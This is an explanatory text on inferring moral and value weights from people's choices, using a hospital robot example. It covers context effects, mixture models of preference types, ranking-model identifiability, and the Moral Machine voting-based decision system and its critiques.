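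This model can also reproduce the 50/25/25 split if each route counts as either fast or quiet, the two features start with equal weights, and each weight falls by 2.08 times the feature's average on the list. With one route of each type, both averages are one half and the split is even. With two quiet corridors, the averages are one third for fast and two thirds for quiet, so the weight of quiet falls by 0.69 more than the weight of fast. The predictions are correct, but they imply that porters care less about quiet when several quiet routes are available, whereas the porters in the example only treated two corridors as one.

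Real data make such estimates even harder to interpret. Tomlinson and Benson found that people who saw more hotels on sale seemed willing to pay more, but they stress that this is a correlation. A similar correlation could arise in the hospital if its route planner lists more fast routes during emergencies, when porters would put punctuality first anyway. The hospital could avoid this by randomly varying the routes shown in low-stakes situations.

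### Errors to remove and norms to add

Whether the robot should copy a context effect depends on what caused it. The 50/25/25 split needs no correction to the porters' priorities. The hospital can group the two quiet corridors as one option before fitting the weights.

There is a good case for removing the effect of a decoy, because a robot that copied it would change its route whenever someone added a useless alternative. Whoever wrote the list of options could then steer the robot. Hao and Lewis don't regard the effect as irrational, however. Someone who can judge the overall value of each plan only roughly may sensibly rely more on simple comparisons, such as noticing that plan A is clearly better than the decoy. In a version with 150 students and monetary gambles, those more influenced by the decoy tended to choose gambles with higher expected winnings, though this result was exploratory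 and didn't hold for the rescue plans. Even if Hao and Lewis are right, the comparisons help people estimate values that don't depend on the decoy, and a robot should try to learn those values.

Other context effects are signs that a norm is missing from the model. Suppose porters follow the norm "don't take the loudest route available". A silent route is four minutes late, and a slightly noisy one is two minutes late. With only these two, the porters take the silent route. If a loud route that arrives on time is added, the slightly noisy one is no longer the loudest, so they can take it. The porters follow the same norm both times, and adding the feature "loudest on offer" to the model removes the apparent inconsistency. Without that feature, the change looks like the compromise effect, which *Learning Context-Dependent Choice Functions* (2019) describes as a gain for a middle option when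 an extreme one joins the list. Since a designer can invent a feature to explain almost any pattern, the hospital should also check that the feature predicts new choices and that porters recognise the norm.

Leaving a feature out of a model can have a large effect. In the war dilemma, if the model left out consent, the weight of civilians would seem to vary between 0.49 and 0.80 for no reason.

The two trolley problems are a harder case. If seeing both problems led people to apply a principle they endorse, their joint answers may be a better guide to their priorities than their separate ones. But Barak-Corren and Bazerman also suggest that some people chose to do nothing because they wanted to avoid a difficult decision, and those answers are a poor basis for setting a norm's weight. To tell which explanation applies, the researchers would have to ask people for their reasons, just as the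 hospital would have to ask a wavering porter.

Surveys sometimes leave out an option that people would prefer. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added two options to each of 307 two-option dilemmas, one a compromise and the other a change to the terms of the conflict, such as involving someone new. People chose the added options about 60% of the time. This shows that many people who answer a two-option survey would rather do something else, but it doesn't prove a context effect, because people would have chosen the added options half the time if all four had been equally attractive. Fifteen language models chose the added options 41% of the time when humans had written them and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had, while people's choices differed little between the two. However, the human-written and GPT-5-written options belonged to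 different dilemmas, so who wrote them may not be the cause of the difference.

A porter who had to choose between waking patients and arriving late might have preferred to phone a nurse to collect the medicine at the ward door. If the nurse was free, that would have satisfied both norms, leaving no conflict for the robot to learn from.

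## Travellers grouped by their priorities

Even when all porters see the same routes, some may put punctuality first and others quiet. A mixture model can then describe them as a few types. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) used a closely related method to sort 388 Swiss train travellers into three groups, based on nine choices from each traveller.

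### Why each person must answer more than once

A simple test for wavering is to put the same conflict to every porter twice. In a wavering hospital, where every porter keeps T with probability 0.7 each time, a porter's two answers agree 58% of the time. In a divided hospital, where 70% of the porters always keep T and 30% always keep Q, they agree every time. In both hospitals, 70% of the pooled answers are for T.

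Real porters probably fall somewhere in between, with several types that each waver a little. Two answers may then be too few. For example, these two populations look the same:

- Half the porters always keep T, and the other half keep it 40% of the time.
- Four fifths of the porters keep T 85% of the time, and the rest keep it 10% of the time.

In both populations, 58% of porters keep T twice, 18% keep Q twice and 24% keep each once. After a third answer, the populations differ, with 11% of porters in one and 15% in the other keeping Q all three times. The hospital would need a few hundred porters to detect this difference reliably. A model with two types of porter has three unknowns (one type's share and each type's probability of keeping T), and each repetition of the question adds one new fact. A model with k types needs 2k − 1 answers per porter to the same question. Answers about other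 conflicts can replace some of the repetitions if the same norm weights apply to all the conflicts.

A mixture model uses the repeated answers by keeping each porter's answers together:

P(one porter's answers) = Σ share(c) × P(answer 1 | c) × P(answer 2 | c) × …, summed over the types c.

### Sorting porters into types

The hospital can't estimate a type's weights without knowing which porters belong to it, and can't sort the porters without knowing the weights. Expectation-maximisation, the usual method, starts from a guess and alternates between the two problems:

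1. Expectation: use the current weights and shares to calculate the probability that each porter belongs to each type.
2. Maximisation: estimate the weights and shares again, counting each porter's answers towards each type in proportion to those probabilities.

Suppose 20 porters each face the conflict between T and Q three times. Twelve always keep T, two keep it twice, two keep it once and four never do, so 42 of the 60 answers favour T, which is again 70%. The hospital guesses that half the porters are punctual and keep T with probability 0.8, and that the other half are quiet and keep it with probability 0.3. If a porter kept T twice and Q once, the probability of those answers is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 for a punctual porter and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 for a quiet one. The porter is therefore punctual with probability 0.128/(0.128 + 0.063), or 67%, and about two thirds of each of their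 answers counts towards the punctual type.

After one round, the punctual type's share is 66%, and the probability of keeping T is 0.94 for the punctual type and 0.23 for the quiet type. After many rounds, the share settles at 69% and the probabilities at 0.96 and 0.14. In the Bradley-Terry model, T's weight is about 3.1 higher than Q's for the punctual type and about 1.8 lower for the quiet type. A single set of weights fitted to all 60 answers would give the same difference of 0.85 as before, which describes neither type.

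*Users as Annotators* (2025) explains that these rounds never make the data less probable under the model, but they can stop before reaching the best fit. If the hospital had guessed 0.7 for both types, every porter would have been equally likely to belong to either, and the estimates would never have moved. Starting from several different guesses is therefore safer.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes a simpler version that uses hard assignment, which places each person entirely in the type that fits them best. This can create groups that don't exist. Suppose every porter keeps T with probability 0.7 and answers three times. Hard assignment to two types can put 78% of the porters in a group that keeps T 81% of the time and the other 22% in a group that keeps it 29% of the time, although the porters are identical and their answers differ only by chance. With enough porters, the best-fitting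 mixture model would give both types a 0.7 probability of keeping T.

### Shared meanings and separate weights

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also used hard assignment. Each traveller had chosen between two train routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, price, number of changes and headway, which is the time between trains. The researchers assumed that three values guided these choices: saving time, saving money and comfort. A value is broader than a norm, but its weight settles conflicts in the same way. Their model has three parts:

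- A grounding, which scores how well each route serves each value. It is the same for everyone.
- Several sets of weights on the values. The weights in each set are positive and add up to 1.
- An assignment of each person to one set of weights.

Comparisons such as "this route is more comfortable than that one" tell us the order of the scores but not their size, which affects which weights can fit a traveller's preferences. Suppose a traveller likes route 1 best and route 3 least. The routes score 1, 0 and 0.3 on time, and 0, 1 and 0.3 on money. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which match this order. If route 3 scored 0.7 on money instead, the order on each value would stay the same, but route 3's total would always lie between the other two, so no weights could put it last.

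The researchers therefore learned the scores and the weights together, giving priority to getting the order on each value right. With a single set of weights for everyone, this matched 80.7% of the travellers' choices on average, compared with 75.0% when they fixed the scores first. The researchers wrote the rules for each value themselves, and the travellers never said what the values meant to them. One route counted as more comfortable than another if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway. If it had only one of these, the model could score comfort freely. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that people in a multicultural society may not share one meaning for each value.

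### Representativeness and conciseness

The researchers judge a set of groups by two measures. Representativeness is the share of a person's choices that their group's weights predict correctly, averaged over everyone. If there are two travellers, and the weights predict all nine of one's choices and six of the other's nine, representativeness is 0.83. Conciseness measures how different the groups are. It is the smallest share of comparisons on which any two groups' weights favour different routes. If groups A and B differ on 50% of comparisons, A and C on 60%, and B and C on 10%, conciseness is 0.10, which suggests that B and C are nearly the same group.

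Giving everyone their own weights would maximise representativeness, but it would produce many near-duplicates. The researchers therefore look for the groups with the highest value of

index = conciseness / (1 − representativeness)

The search keeps a small collection of candidate solutions. At each step it picks one, favouring those that score well. To help it escape from poor solutions, it sometimes alters the chosen candidate at random by adding or removing a group, moving travellers between groups and changing the weights slightly. It then runs a few rounds of expectation-maximisation. Each round assigns every traveller to the best-fitting group, then adjusts the scores and weights to fit the choices better while pushing the two most similar groups apart.

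### Three groups of travellers

With three groups, the averages over ten runs were:

| Group | People | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.865 |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.797 |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.816 |

Overall representativeness was 0.845, or about 7.6 of each traveller's nine choices, and conciseness was 0.429. The researchers knew the purpose of each trip but did not use it to form the groups. Business trips made up 23% of the trips in the time group, compared with 9% overall. Shopping trips made up 16% of the cost group, compared with 8% overall, and the people in that group had lower incomes and less access to a car. The link with business trips is firmer, because the time group had about 20 business travellers where about eight would be expected, while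 the cost group had about six shoppers where three would be expected.

The comfort group is more doubtful. The single set of weights fitted to everyone put 0.99 on comfort, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect this is because the model could score comfort freely in 28% of cases. A comfort score with that much freedom can absorb preferences unrelated to comfort. When the researchers relaxed the priority on getting each value right, the time group disappeared. The new groups were 166 people who weighted cost and comfort equally, 149 who cared mostly about comfort and 73 who cared mostly about cost.

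The data may not need groups. A single neural network with no values and no groups matched 96% of the choices, so travellers may disagree less than the three groups suggest. But each traveller compared different routes, so the network may have memorised their answers. Testing predictions on choices left out of the fitting would help to decide, but the researchers report no such test. No one answered the same question twice either, so the 15% of choices that the groups don't match could be due to travellers being inconsistent or to a poor fit.

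### How many groups to keep

The researchers tried maximums of two to 12 groups, and the search always produced the maximum number. Representativeness rose with the number of groups, while conciseness fell. The index was highest with two groups, but two groups raised representativeness only from 0.807 to 0.815, so the researchers chose three.

Some of the rise in representativeness as groups are added is automatic. Someone who tosses a coin for all nine choices will match any fixed set of weights half the time on average. But if two groups disagree on every comparison, the better match will agree with 64% of that person's choices on average. The number of groups also limits conciseness. Two groups can disagree on every comparison, but when three groups each choose between two routes, at least two must agree, so conciseness can't exceed two thirds.

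The number of groups also depends on the formula. A 2026 paper by some of the same researchers instead uses (1 − representativeness)/(1 + conciseness), where lower is better. Three groups of travellers would score 0.108, and two groups would score lower only if their conciseness was above about 0.71. A better test would be to set aside one choice from each traveller and check whether an extra group helps predict it.

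### Different mixtures with the same rankings

The hospital could also ask each porter to rank all the norms. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to whole rankings. Each norm has a positive value, and a porter picks the top norm with probability proportional to its value, then picks the next from those that remain in the same way. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that with k types and at most 2k − 1 options, there are always different mixtures that produce the same distribution over rankings, so one ranking per person is not always enough to tell mixtures apart.

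Two types and three norms fall within this limit. Following the construction in their proof gives these two populations:

| Population | Share of porters | Value of T | Value of Q | Value of D | Chance of putting T above Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 57% |
| A | 30% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 89% |
| B | 20% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 33% |
| B | 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 75% |

In both populations, 52% of rankings put T first, 29% put it second and 19% put it last, while Q and D share the other places equally. But both types in population A tend to put T above Q, while a fifth of the porters in population B tend to put T below both other norms. The hospital could not tell the populations apart by collecting more rankings, so it could not find out whether this minority exists.

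Zhao and colleagues show that rankings of four or more options always distinguish mixtures of two types. For more types, they prove a weaker property, generic identifiability, which means that a mixture picked at random can almost always be recovered. Eight options are enough for this with up to six types, and ten options with up to 24. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) applies the same standard to other ranking models. Zhao and colleagues also warn about an earlier analysis that found four blocs of voters in rankings of five candidates in an Irish election. Five candidates are too few to guarantee that only one set of four blocs explains the votes, so quite different blocs might fit equally well.

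One-against-one conflicts are even less informative. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, prove that if each answer comes from a different person, pairwise answers are never enough to identify two or more types, regardless of the number of norms. With at least four norms, two types can be identified if people rank their top three, rank sets of four, or make single choices from sets of two, three and four. These results don't apply directly to the Swiss travellers, because their nine linked choices carry more information.

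In *MoPLEx*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw the effect in simulated data. A language model that learned from pairwise comparisons sorted them into three or four types no better than chance, but it recovered the types from longer rankings. For people who have ranked only a few replies from a language model, they suggest generating extra replies and placing them at the bottom of each ranking. In a check with separately trained ranking models, over 81% of the added replies scored below the original ones. But nobody had ranked the added replies, so the evidence for the types rests partly on the assumption that people would rank them below the originals.

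### Groups whose members compare whole trips

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extended the train method to series of decisions, such as a porter's round, and trained a policy for each group. The system first sorts people using a fixed set of comparisons between trips. It then trains in a simulated environment, where some of the people regularly compare trips generated during training, and the system sorts everyone again. The new comparisons help because a reward function can rank the original trips correctly and still misjudge trips that nobody has compared.

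The tests used simulated people. In a firefighting task, 15 agents had five different weightings of professional practice against saving lives no matter what. In a driving task, 28 agents had 14 different weightings of reaching the destination, pedestrian safety and comfort. The researchers compared the new method with the 2025 one, which uses only the fixed comparisons, and with PbMORL, which asks for comparisons under many different weights. Because PbMORL doesn't form groups, they assigned each agent to whichever of its weightings fit best.

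| Method | Firefighting: representativeness | Firefighting: largest loss | Driving: representativeness | Driving: largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 method | 0.915 | 46.7 | 0.771 | 18.6 |
| PbMORL | 0.922 | 1.2 | 0.890 | 1.8 |
| 2026 method | 0.968 | 0.2 | 0.908 | 1.5 |

Representativeness is measured here on comparisons that the researchers had set aside. The largest loss is the greatest shortfall, across all weightings of the values, from using the groups' policies instead of the best available ones. The 2025 method predicted 91.5% of the firefighting comparisons correctly, yet its policies were useless, so a method that predicts people's choices well may still not behave as they would want. In the driving task, the 2026 method beat PbMORL on largest loss by less than the variation between runs.

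The 2026 method found four or five groups in the firefighting task, which had five weightings, but only four to six in the driving task, which had 14. The method merges any two groups whose weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value. Even after merging, two groups with different weights sometimes had the same policy, so separating them made no practical difference. Each simulated agent had fixed weights, so the tests don't show how the method would handle people whose priorities waver.

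### One person with several rankings

A mixture gives each person one type, but a porter may put punctuality first on one occasion and quiet on another. *Learning Mixed Membership Mallows Models from pairwise comparisons* (Ding, Ishwar and Saligrama, 2015) gives each person their own blend of a few rankings that everyone shares. One porter might use the ranking T, Q, D 70% of the time and Q, T, D the rest. For every comparison, the porter draws one of these rankings and then follows a noisy version of it. An ordinary mixture is the special case in which each person always draws the same one.

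The noise follows the Mallows model, in which the probability of a ranking is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs of norms it orders differently from the shared ranking and φ is between 0 and 1. If φ is 0, the person always follows the shared ranking, and if φ is 1, every ranking is equally likely. Two norms that are next to each other in the shared ranking keep their order with probability 1/(1 + φ), which is 80% when φ is 0.25.

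Because the porter draws a new ranking each time, one porter's answers look like ordinary wavering. Ding and colleagues find the shared rankings by looking at which answers tend to come from the same people. They borrow a method for finding topics in documents, treating people as documents, comparisons as words and shared rankings as topics. The method works if, for each shared ranking, there is a pair of items that it orders one way and all the others clearly order the other way. In simulations with 100 items and ten random rankings, this condition held 93% of the time without noise and 43% of the time when φ was 0.5. A hospital with a handful of norms has far fewer pairs that could meet the condition.

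The model predicted ratings in a large film dataset better than an earlier version without the Mallows noise, and almost as well as a leading method designed for ratings. Ding and colleagues did not compare it with a mixture model that gives each person one ranking, so the results don't show that people switch between rankings.

If porters do switch rankings, they may not do so at every decision. Suppose a porter puts T first on 70% of nights and Q first on the rest, and keeps the same ranking all night. Two answers from the same night will always agree, while two from different nights will agree 58% of the time. This is the same difference as between the divided and the wavering hospital, but within one person. The hospital would need to record the date of each answer to detect it.

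### Which type to act on

A route planner could show the Swiss travellers the routes that suit their group, and assign new travellers to a group after a few choices. In the example with 20 porters, a new porter has a 69% chance of being the punctual type before answering anything. This rises to 94% after one answer for T, or falls to 10% after one answer for Q. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also studies how to learn a new person's priorities from a few comparisons when the population contains many types.

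The porters share one robot, and a mixture doesn't determine which type it should follow. The hospital could act on the largest type, average the types into one set of weights, or give smaller types a turn or a veto. This choice matters for the Swiss travellers too. The comfort group contains 68% of them, but a planner who used its weights for everyone would favour a different route than the time or cost group's weights do in at least about 43% of comparisons. The 68% also depends on whom the researchers surveyed, and the time group would be larger among business travellers.

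If a porter switches between rankings, the hospital has to choose among one person's priorities. The ranking the porter uses most often may not be the one they would defend if asked.

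## The Moral Machine voting system

A hospital that has sorted its porters into types still has to decide which type its robot should follow. It could instead fit a model to each porter and have the models vote whenever norms conflict. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes such a system for driverless cars, built from models of 1.3 million people. The weight a person gives to each feature of an accident, such as the number of children who would die, works like a norm weight.

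### Thirteen dilemmas per session

The answers came from the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. In each dilemma, a driverless car's brakes have failed, and it will kill one of two groups depending on whether it swerves. The visitor chooses what the car should do. Each group has one to five characters, drawn from 20 types that include a girl, an elderly man, a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog.

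A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve test six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: humans or pets, more or fewer characters, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. The site also randomly varies which group dies if the car stays on course, whether a group is in the car or on the crossing, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The remaining dilemma is completely random.

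*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Participants most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing older ones. Preferences for sparing women and for letting the car stay on course were much weaker.

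About 26 million dilemmas are possible even without the completely random ones, so a visitor almost never sees the same dilemma twice. This rules out the simplest test for wavering, which is to check whether someone answers the same dilemma differently the second time. If someone spares the passengers in one dilemma and the pedestrians in the next, they may have wavered or responded to some other difference between the groups.

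### From answers to a decision

The voting system has four steps:

1. Collect comparisons. Noothigattu and colleagues used an early part of the data, with 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.
2. Fit a model to each person's answers.
3. Combine all the models into one summary model by averaging their weights.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, use the summary model to predict how people would rank the options, and apply a voting rule to those rankings.

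For the second step, the researchers describe each outcome with 23 numbers. One shows whether the group is in the car or on the road, one shows whether it is crossing legally, 20 count the characters of each type, and the last is the total number of characters. A person's score for an outcome is the sum of these numbers multiplied by that person's weights. The researchers then use the Thurstone-Mosteller model, a random utility model like Bradley-Terry but with normally distributed noise:

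P(x over z) = Φ(score of x − score of z)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, so Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) ≈ 0.84 and Φ(2) ≈ 0.98. If a porter keeps T in 14 of 20 conflicts, the weight difference is 0.52 on this scale, compared with 0.85 in the Bradley-Terry model.

The third step is needed because a car in an emergency has a fraction of a second to act, too little time to consult 1.3 million models. Ideally, the summary model would produce the same mix of rankings as all the voters together. Noothigattu and colleagues found no straightforward way to calculate this model, so they matched scores instead. They prove that averaging the weights brings the summary model's noisy score for every outcome as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the average of the voters' noisy scores.

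In the fourth step, the car simply chooses the outcome with the highest average score. Suppose the average weights were 0.4 for sparing an adult, 0.7 for sparing a child and −0.3 for sparing a group crossing illegally. Sparing two adults crossing on a red light would score 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. Sparing a child in the car would score 0.7, so the car would save the child. The researchers intend this step only for dilemmas that the car can't avoid and the law doesn't settle.

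### Why the voting rule makes no difference

Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same rankings, as majority voting and the Borda count did for the five porters who ranked T, Q and D. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, for the summary model, all the usual rules accept the option with the highest score. The proof depends on a relation between two options that they call swap-dominance.

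Suppose a summary model predicts how porters would rank three routes, a, b and c. Each row of this table shows a ranking that puts a above b, followed by the same ranking with a and b exchanged:

| a above b | Share of porters | a and b exchanged | Share of porters |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 33% | b, a, c | 25% |
| a, c, b | 17% | b, c, a | 8% |
| c, a, b | 10% | c, b, a | 7% |

Option a swap-dominates option b if every ranking that puts a above b has at least as large a share as the same ranking with a and b swapped. Here this is true in all three rows.

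The theorem covers summary models with normal or Gumbel noise, including the Plackett-Luce model that produced this table. For these models, the option with the highest score is among the winners under every voting rule that is anonymous, neutral and monotonic. An anonymous rule ignores who cast which ballot, and a neutral rule treats all options alike. Under a monotonic rule, moving a winning option up on some ballots can't make it lose or make a losing option win. The Borda count has these properties, and so do plurality voting, which counts only first places, and the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals an option beats by a majority. In the table, a has 50% of first places against 33% for b, and an average of 1.35 Borda points against 1.07.

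The proof first shows that an option with a higher average score swap-dominates one with a lower score. Suppose option a has a higher average score than option b, and the random draws produce two values for them, u and a smaller value v. With normal noise, a having u and b having v is more probable than the reverse by a factor of e^(2(u − v)(score of a − score of b)), which is more than 1. The values of the other options are independent, so they don't affect the comparison. Summing over all draws that produce a particular ranking with a above b shows that this ranking has a larger share than the same ranking with a and b exchanged. The calculation for Gumbel noise is similar.

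The rest of the proof shows that a rule with the three properties can't elect b and reject a if a swap-dominates b. Suppose a rule did this. In the table, the ranking a, c, b has a larger share than b, c, a. Moving b up to just below a on the ballots that make up this surplus gives a, b, c. Since the rule is monotonic, b still wins and a still loses. Moving a down to b's original position then gives b, c, a. Moving a losing option down can't make it win, so a still loses. After the same changes to the surplus in the other rows, the collection of ballots is the original one with a and b exchanged throughout, so a neutral rule that elected b before must elect a now. But a still loses, which is a contradiction.

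Every rule must elect at least one option, and it can elect another option only if it also elects the one with the highest score. The highest-scoring option is therefore always elected.

Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that, with the Borda count or the Copeland rule, removing losing options never changes the summary model's choice. This rules out reversals like the earlier one, where removing D reversed the Borda order of T and Q. In *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) extend the results to other kinds of noise, such as Poisson and gamma distributions. They argue that designers can therefore justify a decision by citing the good properties of many voting rules at once.

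### The cycles that averaging hides

The theorem is about the summary model, not the voters. This model gives each option one score, and its predicted majorities always prefer the higher score, so they cannot form a cycle. Fioravanti and colleagues note that majorities can cycle in general, though not in models like this one. Majorities across the 1.3 million separate models could still form a cycle.

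Suppose three porters have the following scores for keeping each norm:

| | T | Q | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porter 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Porter 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Porter 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

If the three models vote repeatedly, with noise, T beats Q with 61% of the votes, Q beats D with 61%, and D beats T with 56%. This cycle disappears in the averages, which rank T first, Q second and D third, as porter 1 does. The difference of 0.67 between the averages for T and D also implies that T would get 75% of the votes against D, but it gets only 44% from the three models.

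So the voting rules agree about the summary model only because averaging has already removed the disagreement between voters. When the voters' preferences form a cycle, the theorem doesn't determine which norm should win, and choosing one requires a separate method. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a mixture of a few models might represent the voters more accurately than a single one. Their theorem wouldn't apply to a mixture, though, and they don't specify how to combine its models into a decision.

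### How consistent voters count for more

Porter 1 also had more influence than the others because porter 1's scores were further apart. This is a general feature of averaging. Suppose three porters differ only in how they weigh T against Q. The first has a weight difference of 2 in favour of T, and the other two have a difference of 0.5 in favour of Q. The average is

(2 − 0.5 − 0.5) / 3 ≈ +0.33,

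so the robot always keeps T, although two of the three porters lean towards Q.

In a random utility model, a person with a large weight rarely departs from their usual choice. The first porter keeps T 98% of the time, and the others keep Q 69% of the time. Consistent voters therefore have longer weight vectors. A weight vector is the list of a person's weights, and its length is the square root of the sum of their squares. A vector four times as long counts four times as much in an average.

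This can be reasonable, since a porter who almost always keeps T may care a great deal about it while the others are close to indifferent. If each porter cast many votes, with the probabilities their models give, T would also win the vote narrowly, with 53%. But if the weights were twice as large, with one porter at 4 and two at −1, the average would still favour T, at +0.67, while Q would get 56% of the votes. One porter's effect on the vote is limited because a porter can't keep T more than 100% of the time, but there is no limit to how large a porter's weight can be.

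Consistency is also an unreliable sign of how much someone cares. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, people who relied on more features gave less stable answers. Averaging would give them less influence than people who looked at only one feature. A porter who feels strongly about both norms and is torn between them would have a small weight difference, and so little influence on the result.

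A consistent voter can seem inconsistent if the model leaves out what the voter cares about. Awad and colleagues mention that visitors could follow a simple rule, such as always letting the car go straight on, but the 23 numbers don't record whether the car swerves. The site decides at random which group dies if the car goes straight on, so the answers of someone who followed this rule would look random in the model. With enough answers, that person's fitted weights would be close to zero.

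Fourteen answers are far too few to determine a voter's weights. Of the 23 numbers, 22 are independent, since the total is the sum of the 20 counts. With more unknown weights than answers, some set of weights usually agrees with every answer a person gave. Multiplying all of these weights by ten makes the same answers even more probable, so no finite weights fit best, as happened with a norm that porters never break. Noothigattu and colleagues don't mention any limit on the weights. Without one, the length of a typical voter's weight vector would depend mostly on when the fitting software stopped.

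A simple remedy is to give every vector the same length before averaging. In the example, the three porters would then count as +1, −1 and −1, and the robot would keep Q. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analyze averaging with vectors of length 1, which leaves out the consistent-voter effect. They find that a minority still wins less than its share of disputed cases. Another drawback of equal lengths is that someone who answered at random would count as much as someone with a settled view.

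### What the accuracy figures measure

Noothigattu and colleagues first tested the system on 20 simulated voters, each with ten known weights scattered around a common average. They calculated the Borda winner among five options from these true weights and again from weights fitted to the voters' answers. The two winners matched in 84.3% of cases with 30 answers from each voter and in 92.4% with 100.

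The Moral Machine is harder than the simulation because it has more features and fewer answers per person. When the simulated voters had 20 weights instead of ten, the figures fell to 74.6% and 88.2%. Using 40 voters instead of 20 raised them from 84.3% and 92.4% to 89.3% and 94.9%, which suggests that errors in individual models partly cancel out. With 1.3 million voters they should cancel out much more, provided they aren't all in the same direction. The simulation was also easier for the system because the voters' weights were scattered around one average, with no opposing groups.

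The researchers couldn't run this test on the real data, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would choose together. Instead, they checked how much they lost by replacing all the individual models with a single summary model. For each of 3,000 dilemmas, they repeatedly picked a voter at random and drew a ranking from that voter's fitted model, then found the Borda winner of all these rankings. The summary model chose the Borda winner in 98.2% of cases when there were two options and in 95.1% when there were ten.

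These two figures measure how closely the summary matches the fitted models, not how closely it matches people. Both sides of the comparison use the same fitted weights, so if every model gave too much weight to pets, for example, both sides would make the same mistake and the agreement would be just as high. If the fitted models are roughly right, the figures do suggest that long vectors and hidden cycles rarely changed the winner in the Moral Machine data. In the comparison, each selected voter casts one ballot, however long their vector is.

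### Borrowing from other people's answers

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, address the shortage of answers per person. They assume that the weights of people in a group, such as a country, follow a normal distribution around the group average. A hierarchical model jointly estimates that average, the spread around it and each person's weights. When someone has given only a few answers, the estimate of their weights stays close to the group average.

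For example, suppose the porters in a hospital have an average weight difference of 1 in favour of T, with a standard deviation of 0.5. One porter's own answers suggest a difference of 1 in favour of Q, with a standard error of 1. The model combines the two values, weighting each by one over its squared uncertainty:

(1/0.5² × 1 + 1/1² × (−1)) / (1/0.5² + 1/1²) = (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6.

The model therefore predicts that this porter leans towards T. If the porter gave 16 times as many answers, pointing the same way, the standard error would fall to 0.25 and the estimate would become (4 − 16)/20 = −0.6, in favour of Q.

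Kim and colleagues also reduce the number of weights by describing the characters with 18 shared features, such as "old", "female" and "doctor". The model learns which weights tend to go together, so if people who give a high weight to babies also give a high weight to pregnant women, a person's answer about one helps to estimate their weight for the other.

To test the hierarchical model, the researchers drew respondents from a pool of 10,000 people who had completed a session. They fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. Its predictions became more accurate as the number of respondents grew from four to 128. Accuracy didn't improve when they fitted each person separately, because that method couldn't use other people's answers. The hierarchical model was also more accurate than a single set of weights shared by everyone.

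In 22,451 answers from 1,727 Americans, people also took longer when the model gave the two outcomes similar probabilities.

Hierarchical fitting would reduce the consistent-voter effect, because it stops anyone's weights from growing without limit. But it also pulls the estimated weights of people with unusual priorities towards the average. The porter in the example may really have put Q first, and would need to give many more answers to show it. If a hospital is sharply divided, the model will estimate a large spread and pull people less towards the average. But it still assumes a normal distribution, which has a single peak in the middle, where a divided hospital may have hardly anyone.

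### Preferences that a forced choice can't show

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose which of two groups to save, so they couldn't say that a difference between the groups shouldn't matter. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this affected the results with 2,352 people from Britain and the United States. Of those who had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women. Of those who could also ask the car to treat both equally, 97.9% did so. In a third study, 993 Americans compared a car that used only features such as the number of people with a car that also considered age, gender and status, and 89.9% preferred the first.

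In a published reply, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues point out that the equal-treatment option was the only one without the word "kill". People might have liked it less if it had proposed killing men and women indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had used a more neutral wording in their second study, and on half the questions the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points. But large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), so the wording doesn't explain the main result for these features.

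Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data on what visitors said they wanted. After a session, visitors could adjust nine sliders, one for each factor, and the middle position meant the factor shouldn't count. Among 585,531 people, the most common position for gender, fitness and status was the middle. This fits the weak preferences for gender and fitness in the dilemmas, but not visitors' tendency to save high-status characters. People wanted the car to spare humans, larger groups, the young and those crossing legally. The sliders started near the position each person's earlier answers implied, which may have influenced where people left them.

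The two teams' results differ most on age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, while the slider users favoured the young. Both teams' results suggest that many people would not want a car to consider gender, fitness or status.

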